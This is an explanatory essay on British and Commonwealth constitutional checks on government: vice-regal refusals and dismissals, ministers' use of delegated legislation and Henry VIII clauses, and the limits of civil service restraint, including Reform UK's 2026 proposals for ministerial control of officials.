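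In British Columbia's election of May 2017, Premier Christy Clark's Liberals won 43 of the 87 seats, the New Democrats 41 and the Greens three. The New Democrats and Greens agreed to work together and defeated Clark 44 to 42 in a June confidence vote. She asked Lieutenant Governor Judith Guichon for another election, arguing that such an evenly divided legislature could not work. Guichon refused because voters had chosen that legislature only seven weeks earlier and its majority supported another government. She appointed the New Democrat leader, John Horgan, who governed for more than three years before calling an election.

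Both refusals met Lagassé's two conditions when they were made. Byng's looks worse mainly because he overestimated Meighen's support. Guichon had better evidence of Horgan's support, because the two parties had signed an agreement and had just won a vote. Even so, Horgan had a majority of one and could have lost power as quickly as Meighen did, and people would then have judged Guichon's decision much more harshly.

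### Prorogations in 2008 and 2019

In late 2008 Stephen Harper led a Conservative minority government in Canada that had won an election weeks before. The Liberals and New Democrats agreed to form a coalition with the support of the Bloc Québécois, which favours Quebec's independence, and planned to defeat him on 8 December. On 4 December Harper asked Governor General Michaëlle Jean to prorogue Parliament. She agreed after a meeting of more than two hours and gave no public reasons. In her defence, Harper had not yet lost a confidence vote and Parliament was to return on 26 January to consider a budget. But the delay helped him survive. The Liberals replaced their leader, the coalition collapsed and the budget passed.

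The Queen approved Johnson's prorogation in August 2019, following the convention that a monarch acts on the prime minister's advice. She gave no public reasons. Lagassé told the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act that clear examples of a refusal to prorogue are hard to find. The case for refusing was therefore much weaker than if Johnson had requested a second election, and he had not lost a confidence vote. The Supreme Court later held that his advice was unlawful, so the Queen had followed the convention in approving a prorogation that had no legal effect.

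The judges in that case expressed no view on whether the Queen could refuse to prorogue Parliament, noting that nobody had argued that she could. Blackburn nonetheless cites the judgment as confirmation that the monarch's role in prorogation is automatic. Lord Grocott, a member of the Joint Committee, observed that critics had blamed Johnson and not the Queen. Her approval protected her neutrality, but it left MPs dependent on the courts to reopen Parliament.

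### The dismissal of Gough Whitlam

Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in Australia's House of Representatives, but not in the Senate. In October 1975 the opposition used the Senate to hold up supply, the bills that fund the government. On 11 November Whitlam went to see the Governor-General, Sir John Kerr, to request an election for half the Senate. Kerr dismissed him instead, arguing that a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must either resign or call a general election. He appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, on condition that Fraser get the funding passed and call an election.

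The Senate passed the bills that afternoon. The House of Representatives then voted no confidence in Fraser, but Kerr dissolved both houses. Fraser won the December election by a landslide.

Kerr's defenders say that he broke a deadlock and let the voters decide. His critics reply that the money would have lasted weeks longer, that the opposition might have given way, and that Whitlam had the confidence of the house that determines who governs. The election showed that voters did not want Whitlam back, but not that they approved of how Kerr removed him. Kerr faced angry protests and left office early, in 1977.

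Kerr also had reason to fear for his own job. A governor-general holds office on the prime minister's advice, and Whitlam had chosen Kerr. Letters released by Australia's national archives in 2020 show that the Queen's private secretary had told Kerr that the Queen would be reluctant to remove him but would ultimately have to follow Whitlam's advice. Kerr therefore gave Whitlam no warning, and so no chance to reconsider. Guichon was safer in 2017 because the federal government chooses lieutenant governors, so Clark could not have had her removed.

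### The cost of using the powers

A British prime minister cannot simply have the monarch replaced, but Blackburn argues that a monarch who acted against one of the main parties would risk forced abdication or the end of the monarchy. He could accept some discretion for a head of state who was elected or appointed on merit for a fixed term, but not for one chosen by "accident of birth". Grocott similarly objected that a hereditary monarch who refused a dissolution would be telling an elected politician not to consult the voters.

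Twomey disagrees that neutrality requires inaction. She thinks the head of state can defend the constitution without taking a party's side, and says governors have nearly always done so without much controversy, except in 1926 and 1975. In her view, a monarch who rubber-stamps decisions is only a tourist attraction and is easier to abolish. This is a good reason why a monarch might want to keep the powers, but it does not make using them safer. Lagassé adds that British politicians try much harder than politicians elsewhere to keep the monarch out of such decisions.

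### Whether an unused power can deter

Petley notes that no monarch has refused a dissolution since before 1832. Twomey argues that the formal record is misleading because the powers usually work through private questions, such as whether a request is wise. For example, a leading scholar described George V's approval of a dissolution as automatic. Years later, a biography revealed that the King had considered refusing and agreed only because he could find nobody else to form a government.

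Peter Hennessy described a similar case to the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act. After the election of February 1974 left no party with a majority, palace and government officials considered what would happen if Edward Heath stayed on, lost a vote on his programme and asked for a second election. They expected the Queen to refuse and send for Harold Wilson. Heath resigned before any such vote. Hennessy believes that someone then hinted to Wilson, who led a minority government, that he should wait as long as possible before requesting another election. Wilson waited until October. He may have had political reasons for waiting, and Hennessy admits that he never established exactly what happened.

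Sedwill argues more broadly that the monarchy matters less for the power it exercises than for "the power they deny". Soldiers and officials owe their loyalty to the Crown, not personally to the prime minister. But he adds that this arrangement works only if nobody tests it. That makes the deterrent hard to assess, because the power would go unused whether it deterred everyone or had lapsed.

Any deterrent is also weakest against governments with secure majorities, which are the ones Hailsham's argument concerns. King, Clark, Harper and Johnson all lacked a majority in the elected house, and Whitlam lacked one in the Senate. A prime minister with a secure majority meets none of the usual conditions for a refusal, because no other government could win the support of the Commons. The main exception is a leader whose own party has turned against them. Sedwill distinguishes a dissolution for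 the government from a "personal" one that a prime minister seeks in order to stay in power. If the monarch might refuse a personal dissolution, a prime minister cannot so easily frighten rebels with an early election, a threat that Hailsham thought kept MPs obedient.

A member of the House of Lords Constitution Committee asked Sedwill about a government that used a compliant Parliament to appoint judges for their politics and abolish habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Sedwill replied that the sovereign "could not become directly involved". He would rely on the courts and on Parliament, including the Lords' veto over extending Parliament's term. But judges could enforce only existing law, which such a government would be changing.

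## Law-making by ministers through delegated legislation

Ministers can often change the law without a new Act by using delegated legislation, which is law they make under a power that an existing Act gives them. It is usually made by statutory instrument, a document containing regulations, orders or rules. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) puts the number at about 3,500 instruments a year, of which Parliament needs to consider only about 1,000. Parliament passes a few dozen Acts a year. Judges can quash an instrument if the minister had no power to make it, but they cannot strike down an Act.

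### Four routes through Parliament

The Act that grants the power, known as the parent Act, normally also sets the procedure for using it. The Hansard Society's *Delegated Legislation* describes four main procedures and gives each one's usual share of the instruments that ministers lay before (formally present to) Parliament.

| Procedure | When the minister can make the law | What Parliament can do | Usual share |
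|---|---|---|---|
| Made negative | Before laying it | Reject it within 40 days | About two-thirds |
| Draft negative | After 40 days, if neither House objects | Reject the draft within 40 days | Rare |
| Draft affirmative | After the Commons, and usually the Lords, approve it | Approve or reject the draft | 20–25% |
| Made affirmative | Before laying it | Approve it, usually within 28 or 40 days, or it lapses | Normally rare |

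Under the negative procedures, Parliament is treated as consenting to an instrument unless either House votes to reject it. MPs who object are not guaranteed a debate or vote before the 40 days run out. An affirmative instrument is debated, though in the Commons this normally happens in a small temporary committee before the whole House votes.

Under the made affirmative procedure, a new law takes effect before either House has voted on it, so the procedure is meant for emergencies. Ministers used it for more than 100 Covid regulations between March 2020 and January 2022. A peer quoted in Hansard (2022) was "staggered" at how keen ministers had become to use it.

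Whichever procedure applies, Parliament can accept or reject the instrument but cannot amend it, because the minister makes it. A few Acts, such as the Census Act 1920, are exceptions and allow amendments. Neither House examines the instrument line by line, it does not pass back and forth between them, and each House debates it at most once.

### How the 2023 protest regulations became law

The Public Order Act 1986 lets a senior police officer impose conditions on a march or assembly that may cause "serious disruption to the life of the community". Anyone who knowingly breaks the conditions commits a crime. The Act did not define the phrase, and the police complained that it was unclear.

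In 2022 Parliament added examples of serious disruption to the Act, such as a "significant delay" to urgent deliveries or a "prolonged disruption" of access to essential services. It also allowed the home secretary to amend these examples by regulations to make "provision about the meaning" of serious disruption. Lawyers call a power to change an Act by regulation a Henry VIII clause, after the Tudor king's reputation for ruling by decree. While the bill was in the Commons, a minister, Victoria Atkins, assured MPs that the threshold for police action would be "clarified, not changed".

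In early 2023 the government tried to lower that threshold by proposing amendments to the Public Order Bill, so that "serious disruption" in the 1986 Act would include any disruption that was "more than minor". The Lords rejected the amendments, and the government did not ask the Commons to restore them. Instead it put substantially the same change into draft regulations, aimed at protests like those of the climate group Just Stop Oil, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Committee questions Government bringing forward public order proposals previously rejected* (2023). The Home Office estimated that the police would intervene in protests up to 50% more often.

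The regulations took seven weeks to go from draft to law. The timeline in UK Parliament's *Public Order Act 1986 (Serious Disruption to the Life of the Community)* shows that the Home Office laid the draft in late April, days before the Public Order Bill became law without the change. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, a group of peers who examine delegated legislation, considered the draft on 9 May. It warned that the draft would lower the threshold, criticised the government for consulting only the police, and said that ministers had never before used regulations to bring back something the Lords had rejected in a bill. The Commons approved the draft on 12 June and the Lords on 13 June. The home secretary, Suella Braverman, made it law on 14 June, and it took effect the next day.

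Peers voted twice that evening, according to UK Parliament. Lord Coaker, a Labour spokesman, proposed approving the regulations while regretting the way the government had introduced them, and won by 177 votes to 141. Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green, then proposed refusing approval and lost by 154 votes to 68. At least 109 of the peers who had backed Lord Coaker's proposal therefore did not vote to stop the regulations.

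### Why peers rarely use their veto

Formally, the Lords have more power over most instruments than over bills. The Parliament Acts let the Commons override the Lords on a bill, but they do not cover instruments, so a Lords vote against an instrument blocks it. Even so, the Hansard Society counted only 16 instruments rejected between 1950 and June 2022, 11 by the Commons and five by the Lords. The Commons last rejected one in 1979.

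Hodder Education Magazines' *The dangers of delegated legislation* cites a 2016 lecture in which Lord Judge gave the total as 17 out of 170,000, or one in 10,000. The two counts probably differ because peers passed two motions against one instrument, the 2015 regulations to cut tax credits (payments to people on low incomes).

Those motions show why peers are so cautious. Peers refused to consider the tax credit cuts until the government met certain conditions, but did not reject them outright. The conditions included at least three years of protection for people already receiving the payments. The government dropped the cuts but asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, to review the chamber's powers. He recommended letting the Commons override the Lords on instruments. Ministers decided not to legislate, but warned that they were "prepared to act" if peers challenged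 the Commons again. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Government by Diktat* (2021) said that this warning still mattered.

The joint committee that examined the Salisbury convention in 2006 thought that the Lords could reject an instrument, but only in exceptional circumstances. One of its reasons was that ministers can lay a rejected instrument again. In 1968 the Lords rejected an order imposing sanctions on Southern Rhodesia, then approved a nearly identical one a few weeks later. In practice, rejection is therefore more like a request to think again than a permanent veto. Peers might reject instruments more often if the law described rejection that way. A royal commission proposed in 2000 that the Commons should be able to overrule the Lords on an instrument within three months, but governments never adopted the idea.

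### Liberty's case

Liberty, a campaign group formally named the National Council for Civil Liberties, went to court days after the protest regulations took effect. It argued that Braverman had exceeded her power under the 2022 Act and had consulted unfairly. It also argued that ministers could not lawfully use regulations to make a change that Parliament had rejected in a bill.

In May 2024 the judges agreed that Braverman had exceeded her power and consulted unfairly, according to the High Court's *Liberty v Home Office Press summary* (2024). But they found no constitutional principle that prevents Parliament from approving by regulation what it once rejected in a bill, so this use of regulations, which had troubled peers most, was lawful.

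The government appealed. Labour won the general election before the hearing, and its new home secretary chose to keep defending the regulations, although a Labour peer had led the vote to regret them. Her lawyers argued that Parliament had let the home secretary choose any definition the word "serious" could bear. They also pointed out that the Public Order Act 2023 itself used "more than minor" to define serious disruption for the offences it created.

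The Court of Appeal rejected these arguments in *The National Council for Civil Liberties, R (on the application of)* (2025). Lord Justice Underhill wrote that "serious" implies a high threshold and "minor" a low one, so the two "cannot meet". Parliament's power to give a word an odd meaning in its own Acts does not entitle a minister to do the same. He also thought Parliament was unlikely to have let a minister alter the balance it had struck over the right to protest, even if the government's definition had been possible. When the scope of a Henry VIII clause is in doubt, judges choose the narrower reading.

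The government won one point in the Court of Appeal, which ruled that asking the police for their views did not oblige the home secretary to consult protesters as well (*Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department press summary*, 2025).

Ekins (2024), in *The Government's court defeat on public order regulations*, also thought the High Court was right to read the power narrowly, although he had strongly criticised the prorogation ruling. Quashing an unauthorised regulation is easier to reconcile with parliamentary sovereignty because the judges are holding a minister to the words of an Act. The same reasoning limits what they can do, so Liberty would probably have lost if the 2022 Act had clearly allowed the home secretary to change the threshold.

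Atkins's promise would not have been enough to save the case. The Court of Appeal reached its decision without relying on it, and Atkins had made it on behalf of a home secretary other than Braverman. MPs who worry about how ministers will use a power need to get a limit on it written into the bill.

The court's protection was also slow. The High Court suspended its order pending the appeal, so the police could apply the lower threshold for nearly two years. The government soon returned to Parliament to regain part of what it had lost. The quashed regulations had allowed officers to take account of the cumulative effect of repeated protests. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law that April, goes further and requires the police to consider imposing conditions when the combined effect may be serious disruption, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 public order police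 powers factsheet*. This time, however, MPs and peers could propose changes to the wording.

### Hewart, Donoughmore and the growth of wide powers

Courts can only enforce the limits that the parent Act sets, so critics have long worried about Acts that set hardly any. In 1929 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Hewart, attacked such broad powers in his book *The New Despotism*. One of his examples was section 67 of the Rating and Valuation Act 1925, which let a minister remove any difficulty in bringing the Act into operation and modify the Act itself to do so. Hewart thought it would be hard to imagine "more comprehensive powers".

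A government committee chaired by Lord Donoughmore then examined the practice, and its 1932 report was milder than Hewart's book. The members saw definite advantages in delegation, but doubted that Parliament realised how much power it was giving away or how easily ministers might abuse it. The committee wanted ministers to justify every Henry VIII clause "up to the hilt".

Lord Simon of Glaisdale, a former judge and minister, told the Lords in 1990 that governments had followed this advice for more than 50 years and then suddenly stopped. He overstated their earlier restraint, because the European Communities Act 1972, which took Britain into what became the EU, contained one of the widest Henry VIII clauses ever enacted. But his complaint helped persuade the Lords to set up a committee in 1992, now called the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, to examine the powers that bills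 would give to ministers.

That committee also looks for skeleton bills, which leave so much to regulations that Parliament cannot tell what the policy will be. In the Haulage Permits and Trailer Registration Bill, which prepared for lorry journeys after Britain left the EU, 16 of the 24 clauses contained delegated powers, and each of the first five began with the words "Regulations may". The first Agriculture Bill, in 2018, did not even outline the rules that would replace the EU's farm subsidies. Although MPs can vote against such a bill, they cannot usefully amend a policy that ministers have not yet written down.

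The committee described only four bills as skeletal in its first five years or so, but many more after the vote to leave the EU. The House of Lords Constitution Committee (2018) concluded that ministers were now asking for whatever powers they thought Parliament would accept, regardless of principle, and called this "disturbing".

### The 2021 reports and the government's replies

In November 2021 the two Lords committees on delegated legislation published reports together. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied?* argued that a bill should contain its main policy points and leave only the details of implementation to regulations. The committee's examples of powers that broke this rule included one in a healthcare bill that would have let ministers amend or repeal any Act ever passed, for certain purposes. The committee was more alarmed by what it called disguised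 legislation, in which ministers in effect make law through guidance or protocols that Parliament may never examine.

Both committees said that the pandemic and leaving the EU had worsened the problem but not caused it. They wanted departments to declare when a bill was a skeleton and explain why no alternative would work, and they wanted stricter scrutiny of the regulations that ministers later made under such bills. Lord Blencathra, the chair of the delegated powers committee, was a Conservative criticising his own party's government. He told the Lords that two committees had never before acted together in this way (Hansard, 2023).

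Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the Commons, had given the government's side in evidence and letters to the committees. He agreed that "exceptional times" had not produced model legislation and that a childcare bill in 2015 had been too skeletal. He offered to consider encouraging his colleagues to keep delegated powers to a minimum "where possible". But he defended some skeleton bills, especially just after an election, when a new government wants to keep its promises quickly. The delegated powers committee replied that this put political convenience ahead of principle. It published an update two years later in its *End of Session 2022–23 Report* (2023).

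### The case for delegation

Nobody in this argument wants to abolish delegated legislation. Modern government needs many technical rules, which often need updating. The Hansard Society points out that Parliament lacks the time and capacity to pass them all as Acts, and that doing so would make Acts much longer and harder to understand. Even a Henry VIII clause can be harmless, since ministers need one just to update a name in an old Act. The delegated powers committee has itself recommended adding such a clause to a bill.

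Emergencies are another good reason to delegate, because a government may need new rules within hours. Donoughmore's committee accepted this in 1932, but added that normal parliamentary control should not lapse for longer than the emergency requires. By that standard, the first Covid regulations are much easier to defend than those ministers were still making in the same way nearly two years later. Critics also point out that Parliament can pass an urgent bill quickly, as it did with the Benn Act, and that MPs can at least amend a bill, even a rushed one.

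The argument from limited parliamentary time is weaker, because ministers decide how many bills to introduce and control most of the Commons' time. Officials do compete for space in the timetable, and Tamara Finkelstein, a senior civil servant, told the committees that they always consider using an existing power for this reason. Elizabeth Gardiner, who headed the office that drafts government bills, said that ministers sometimes have political reasons to introduce a bill before they have settled the details. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee replied that such a bill is premature.

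Gardiner's account of the 2015 childcare bill supports the committee. She said anyone who had hoped a skeleton bill would pass easily was soon disappointed, because it "ground to a halt for months" while officials worked out the policy and added it to the bill. But she thought a skeleton was probably unavoidable for a bill on devolution in England, under which different areas could receive different powers.

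Scrutiny of individual instruments is harder to fix because there are so many. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, gives two examples of important instruments that the Commons did not debate. One concerned trade between Great Britain and Northern Ireland, and the other blocked the Scottish Parliament's bill on gender recognition. Fowler's employer, the Hansard Society, wants a system that would let MPs pick out instruments like these.

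A process introduced for Brexit regulations already does part of this. Committees in both Houses could recommend that a regulation go through the affirmative procedure instead of the negative one, and by 2021 the government had accepted every recommendation, although it had no duty to. This record is encouraging, but ministers gave up little by agreeing, since an affirmative instrument almost never fails.

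The dispute continued under Labour. In March 2026 the Hansard Society questioned the home secretary's power to rewrite important immigration rules with minimal scrutiny. The next month it raised similar concerns about a planned bill on EU relations, which could let ministers use Henry VIII powers to keep British law in line with EU rules as they change. Passing a new Act for each change would be slow, and much of the detail would be technical. But unless the bill sets an expiry date, later governments will also be able to use its powers, including governments that the MPs who vote for it would not have trusted with them.

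## The impartial civil service as a restraint on ministers

However much power an Act gives ministers, they need officials to draft the regulations, pay out the money and decide individual cases. Britain has about half a million civil servants, nearly all of whom keep their jobs when the government changes. Administrative restraint is the limit on a government that comes from its need for human officials to carry out its decisions. Officials may advise against a decision, delay it, record it, disclose it or refuse to carry it out. Hailsham listed the civil service among the instruments that a government controls, and the law is closer to his view than to that of others who see it as a guardian of the constitution.

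### From patronage to the Act of 2010

In the early nineteenth century, politicians handed out government jobs as favours. As Chancellor of the Exchequer, William Gladstone commissioned a report on the problem from Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan, who published it in 1854. Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and head of the civil service, writes in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service* (2026) that their main recommendations were to recruit by examination, promote on merit and make all first appointments on a uniform basis, which led to the generalist official who can work in any department.

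Northcote and Trevelyan also wanted legislation. No government passed any for more than 150 years, and ministers managed the service under the prerogative instead, according to the official notes on the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. Yong's *Bureaucracy and Distrust* calls the Act a bare-bones statement of existing practice that Gordon Brown's Labour government rushed through at the end of its time in office.

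Under the 2010 Act, the prime minister manages the civil service as Minister for the Civil Service. Departments must normally choose officials on merit after fair and open competition, and a Civil Service Commission monitors recruitment. The prime minister must also publish a code that requires officials to act with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and to assist the government of the day "whatever its political complexion". Special advisers, whom ministers appoint personally for political help, do not have to be objective or impartial.

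Impartiality restrains both ministers and officials. Ministers cannot fill the civil service with their supporters, and officials must serve an elected government they dislike as well as they served the last one.

In law, officials have little identity separate from their ministers. *Carltona v Commissioners of Works*, a 1943 case about the wartime requisition of a factory, established that officials may take decisions in a minister's name and that those decisions legally count as the minister's own. This is necessary because no minister could personally decide every visa application. But the Carltona principle gives officials no independent authority to oppose the minister.

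In 1985 a jury acquitted Clive Ponting, an official who had leaked government information about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* and said he had acted in the public interest. Sir Robert Armstrong, then cabinet secretary, responded with a memorandum stating that, for practical purposes, the Crown means the government of the day, and that the civil service has "no constitutional personality or responsibility" separate from it. A Civil Service Code later replaced the memorandum, but the code still makes officials accountable to ministers.

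### What officials can do about an improper instruction

Officials can object in several ways, most of which leave the decision with the minister. The table draws on *The Civil Service code* (2015), Treasury rules and case law.

| Step | When officials can use it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Advise against the decision | At any time | The minister should give the advice due weight, but only by convention |
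| Ask the Law Officers, the government's chief legal advisers | The instruction may be unlawful | An authoritative opinion, though the Law Officers are themselves politicians |
| Seek a ministerial direction | The spending may be improper, unworkable or poor value | The minister takes responsibility in writing, and the spending goes ahead |
| Complain under the Code | The instruction conflicts with the Code | The Civil Service Commission can make recommendations |
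| Refuse | The instruction clearly breaks domestic law | The official does not carry it out |
| Resign | Nothing else has worked | Publicity, at the cost of the official's job |

A ministerial direction, a formal order to proceed despite an official's objection, opens a decision to scrutiny but does not block it. The permanent secretary, the most senior official in a department, answers personally to Parliament for its spending. In April 2022 the Home Office's permanent secretary could not confirm that the Rwanda scheme would be good value, because he had too little evidence that it would deter people from crossing the Channel. The home secretary, Priti Patel, directed him to proceed. Their published letters gave critics useful evidence but did not stop the scheme.

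The Code forbids officials to frustrate a decision by "declining to take, or abstaining from, action" that follows from it. It also forbids them to disclose information without authority, although whistleblowing law may protect some disclosures. If an instruction is too urgent to allow time for a complaint, an official who objects should carry it out, unless that would clearly break the law, and record the objection immediately afterwards.

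### The limits of refusal

The courts examined the duty to refuse in a dispute over the Rwanda Act, which let a minister decide whether to obey interim orders from the European Court of Human Rights. In April 2024 the Cabinet Office issued guidance that if a minister ignored an order not to remove someone, officials would have to carry out the removal. The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, argued that the Code's duty to "comply with the law" included international law, so officials would have to refuse. The Code's earlier wording supported this argument, because until 2006 it referred expressly to international law and treaty obligations, and when the government dropped those words it said they were implicit in the rest.

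Chamberlain (2024) rejected the union's claim in *FDA v Cabinet Office*, the day after the Conservatives lost the general election. He agreed that ignoring such an order would clearly breach international law. But a treaty creates duties in British law only if Parliament incorporates it, and Parliament had not incorporated the duty to obey these orders. Ministers could therefore ignore one under British law, and officials would have to help. Dunton (2024) reports in *High Court rejects civil service union's Rwanda scheme challenge* that the union said the judgment at least gave useful clarity.

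Chamberlain observed that ministers almost always need officials to carry out their decisions, so if officials had to refuse any clear breach of international law, ministers would find it practically impossible to commit one. He accepted this result for domestic law, where officials must refuse a clearly unlawful instruction even if obeying it would not make them personally liable. But where lawyers see only a risk that the courts will rule against the government, the minister may take that risk and officials must help.

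The civil service's ability to restrain ministers depends heavily on how government lawyers describe legal risk, and ministers can influence that. Suella Braverman, as attorney general, changed the lawyers' guidance in 2022, mostly because she thought they had become too cautious. Labour replaced her guidance two years later. A government with a majority can also pass an Act that makes an otherwise unlawful instruction lawful.

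### Helen MacNamara's warning

Yong, citing the journalist Tim Shipman, reports that in 2019 Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, suggested ignoring the Benn Act's requirement to ask the EU to delay Brexit. When officials warned that the police might come, the two men imagined barricading themselves inside 10 Downing Street until the police dragged them out, which they thought would make a perfect photograph. Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, told them that the civil service would not protect them and that the police did not work for them. "We all work for the Queen," she said. They dropped the idea, and Johnson sent the letter requesting the delay.

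Yong offers two readings of this episode. In the first, officials guarded the constitution by warning Johnson several times, and he obeyed the law. The second emphasises how much they had helped him. Senior officials reassured the Palace about his plan to prorogue Parliament, and one defended keeping legal advice about the plan from the cabinet as "questionable but not unconstitutional". MacNamara continued to work for Johnson during the pandemic.

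Both readings fit the rule that Chamberlain later described. Officials helped Johnson while the law was uncertain and stopped once it was clear. The law became clear only because the Commons, which Johnson did not control, had passed the Benn Act. MacNamara's warning, with its memorable appeal to the Queen, would have been much weaker without the Act.

### Yong's forecast of capitulation

Yong doubts that a duty to the Crown could restrain ministers on its own. The Crown can mean the monarch, the government or the state, and its interests are hard to identify when they differ from those of ministers. The practices that supporters of the idea cite, such as officials' talks with opposition parties before an election, are narrow exceptions, and the talks need the prime minister's permission.

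In Yong's account, officials' first duty is responsiveness, or readiness to do what the current government wants. He derives it from ministerial responsibility, the doctrine that ministers answer to Parliament for their departments and officials answer to ministers. Two principles qualify this duty. Public integrity requires officials to obey the law and give honest advice, and constrained partisanship forbids them from helping one government so eagerly that the next could not trust them. Yong expects ministers to win most conflicts between these principles and responsiveness, because Chamberlain interpreted the Code in light of ministerial responsibility. Even "speaking truth to power" is often a kind of responsiveness, since an official who warns of trouble next year may be protecting interests the minister has overlooked.

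To test how much protection this leaves, Yong imagines a populist "Transform" government with a small majority, a hostility to expertise and little patience with established institutions. He considers only what it could do to the civil service without passing an Act:

- It could merge or abolish departments, usually by orders that Parliament barely examines.
- It could make large numbers of officials redundant. The coalition government cut about 100,000 posts between 2010 and 2015.
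- It could appoint any number of special advisers. They may not manage officials, but they could control who gets to see the minister.
- It could rewrite guidance, as Braverman did for government lawyers.
- It could simply ignore official advice.

Yong thinks officials would at first try to make the new policies work. They would ask ministers what they wanted, suggest alternatives and perhaps be over-eager to prove their loyalty. If ministers made clear that some advice was unwelcome, officials might gradually stop giving it. Some might leak information or work slowly, but both would normally breach the Code.

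Some civil servants have resigned over policies they objected to. Elizabeth Wilmshurst left the Foreign Office in 2003 over the legality of invading Iraq, and the invasion went ahead. Sir Jonathan Jones, the head of the government's legal service, resigned in 2020 over a bill that would have broken an agreement with the EU. The government later dropped the offending clauses, but only after the Lords had voted against them and ministers had reached a deal with the EU.

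Officials in this position would not know when obeying ministers had made them complicit, or whether they could do more good by staying. If the principled ones left, ministers would face less resistance from the rest. Yong therefore forecasts "responsiveness and eventual capitulation".

Yong's account of the law is convincing, but the forecast is less certain because no British government has tried anything like this. He acknowledges that the civil service has survived many attempts at reform, and that ministers' instructions are rarely specific, so officials use their own judgment at nearly every stage. A government that drove out experienced staff might also struggle to carry out its plans. This would restrain ministers, but it would hamper useful policies as much as harmful ones.

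### Political control of senior officials in four countries

Ministers can politicise a civil service by giving official posts to party supporters, or by promoting career officials who please them and removing those who do not. The Canadian political scientist Peter Aucoin used the term "promiscuous partisanship" for officials becoming equally partisan for whichever party is in power. The four large Westminster countries give ministers different amounts of control over the heads of departments.

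| Country | Who chooses them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Prime minister, from candidates who have passed a merit competition | Ministers, in practice |
| Canada | Prime minister | Prime minister, at any time |
| Australia | Prime minister, for up to five years | Prime minister |
| New Zealand | Public Service Commissioner; ministers can reject the choice, but only publicly | Commissioner, with ministers' agreement |

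Australian prime ministers have freely used their power to remove departmental secretaries. John Howard removed six when he took office in 1996, and Scott Morrison removed five in a reorganisation in 2019. In 1999 Paul Barratt, the head of the defence department, went to court to keep his job. The judges held that he was entitled to a hearing, but that a minister's loss of trust in him could justify his dismissal. Critics worry that officials with so little job security will not speak up, a concern that grew after Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for collecting welfare debts.

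Officials can also become partisan on their own initiative. In 2023 the Australian government dismissed Mike Pezzullo, the head of the home affairs department, after the press published years of his private messages to a Liberal Party insider and an inquiry found that he had failed to act apolitically.

Michael Wernick, Canada's most senior civil servant, announced his departure in 2019. Opposition parties had accused him of partisanship over his evidence about the prosecution of SNC-Lavalin, an engineering company. He concluded that he could no longer have a relationship of trust with their leaders, one of whom might have become prime minister at that year's election. The principle of constrained partisanship is meant to prevent this kind of breakdown in trust.

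British ministers can also remove officials they do not want, whatever the formal rules. In September 2022 the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, asked the Treasury's permanent secretary, Sir Tom Scholar, to leave. The prime minister, Liz Truss, supported the decision. About two weeks later Kwarteng announced large tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them, and the government's borrowing costs jumped. Truss dismissed Kwarteng the following month. Scholar might have warned against the plan, but it is unclear whether Kwarteng would have listened.

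Sir Chris Wormald became cabinet secretary in December 2024, and Keir Starmer told him to achieve the "complete rewiring of the British state". He left in early 2026. The Institute for Government urged Starmer to split the job before filling it, but Wormald's successor, Antonia Romeo, became both cabinet secretary and head of the civil service.

These cases show that political leaders can replace senior officials. They are weaker evidence that advice has become less honest, because advice to ministers is mostly private and an official who holds back a warning leaves no record of it. New Zealand's system gives officials the most protection because ministers who reject the commissioner's choice must do so openly.

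### Reform UK's plan to let ministers hire and fire

Danny Kruger, the MP who leads Reform UK's preparations for government, thinks British ministers have too little control over officials. Kruger (2026) argues in *When Nigel Farage enters No 10* that civil servants should answer to ministers, ministers to Parliament, and Parliament to the people. He says ministers now take the blame when public services fail, although they cannot choose their own staff, while the officials who gave the advice and managed the budget face no sanction. He wants ministers to be able to appoint and dismiss permanent secretaries and the officials who work most closely with them.

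Kruger also argues that the present system performs badly. In *Storm and Sunshine* (2025), he complains that officials have to change jobs every two years to win promotion, so departments lose expertise. In one year, existing civil servants won 74% of the competitions for top posts. He wants better pay for good performance, more recruits from outside and heavy job cuts. He partly blames politicians, who often fail to tell departments what they are trying to achieve.

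In May 2026 Kruger published a fuller plan, "Fixing the Centre", which would abolish the Cabinet Office and divide the cabinet secretary's work between a political chief of staff, a political chief secretary and a chief executive for the civil service. He argued that these were "distinct jobs", according to Civil Service World's *Reform UK would break up cabinet secretary role into 'multiple jobs'*. In a piece also titled *'Fixing the Centre'*, Martin Stanley, a former official who blogs as ukcivilservant, said the plan would bring Britain much closer to presidential government, but that as far as he could see it was not official party policy.

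Kruger then said that Reform UK would repeal the 2010 Act and replace the Code with a shorter one. Dunton (2026), in *'Wrecking ball'*, reports that he wants no official to be able to claim a duty "to the constitution itself or to the Crown" rather than to the elected government. By September Kruger was saying that the party would gradually replace much of the top of the service with political appointees.

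Kruger's view of officials' duties is fairly orthodox. As Towler notes, "Fixing the Centre" opens with a quotation from the Armstrong memorandum. Romeo could be accused of inconsistency, because she calls the Carltona principle the core rule of the civil service, but her published objectives include acting as a "guardian of the constitution", a role Kruger thinks no unelected official should have.

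Ministers can already remove a permanent secretary, as Scholar's departure shows, but the 2010 Act limits whom they can choose as a replacement. The new part of Kruger's proposal is that it would remove this limit.

### Replies from Yong, the Institute and the unions

Kruger cited a lecture by Yong as evidence that officials were preparing to resist a government they disapproved of. In *The Civil Service* (2026), Yong replies that he had said officials must support the elected government and that resistance would have little or no legal basis. He had discussed resistance only as a hypothetical. Yong adds that the FDA case dismissed the idea that the civil service has its own constitutional personality, but the judge, Chamberlain, found it unnecessary to decide the point.

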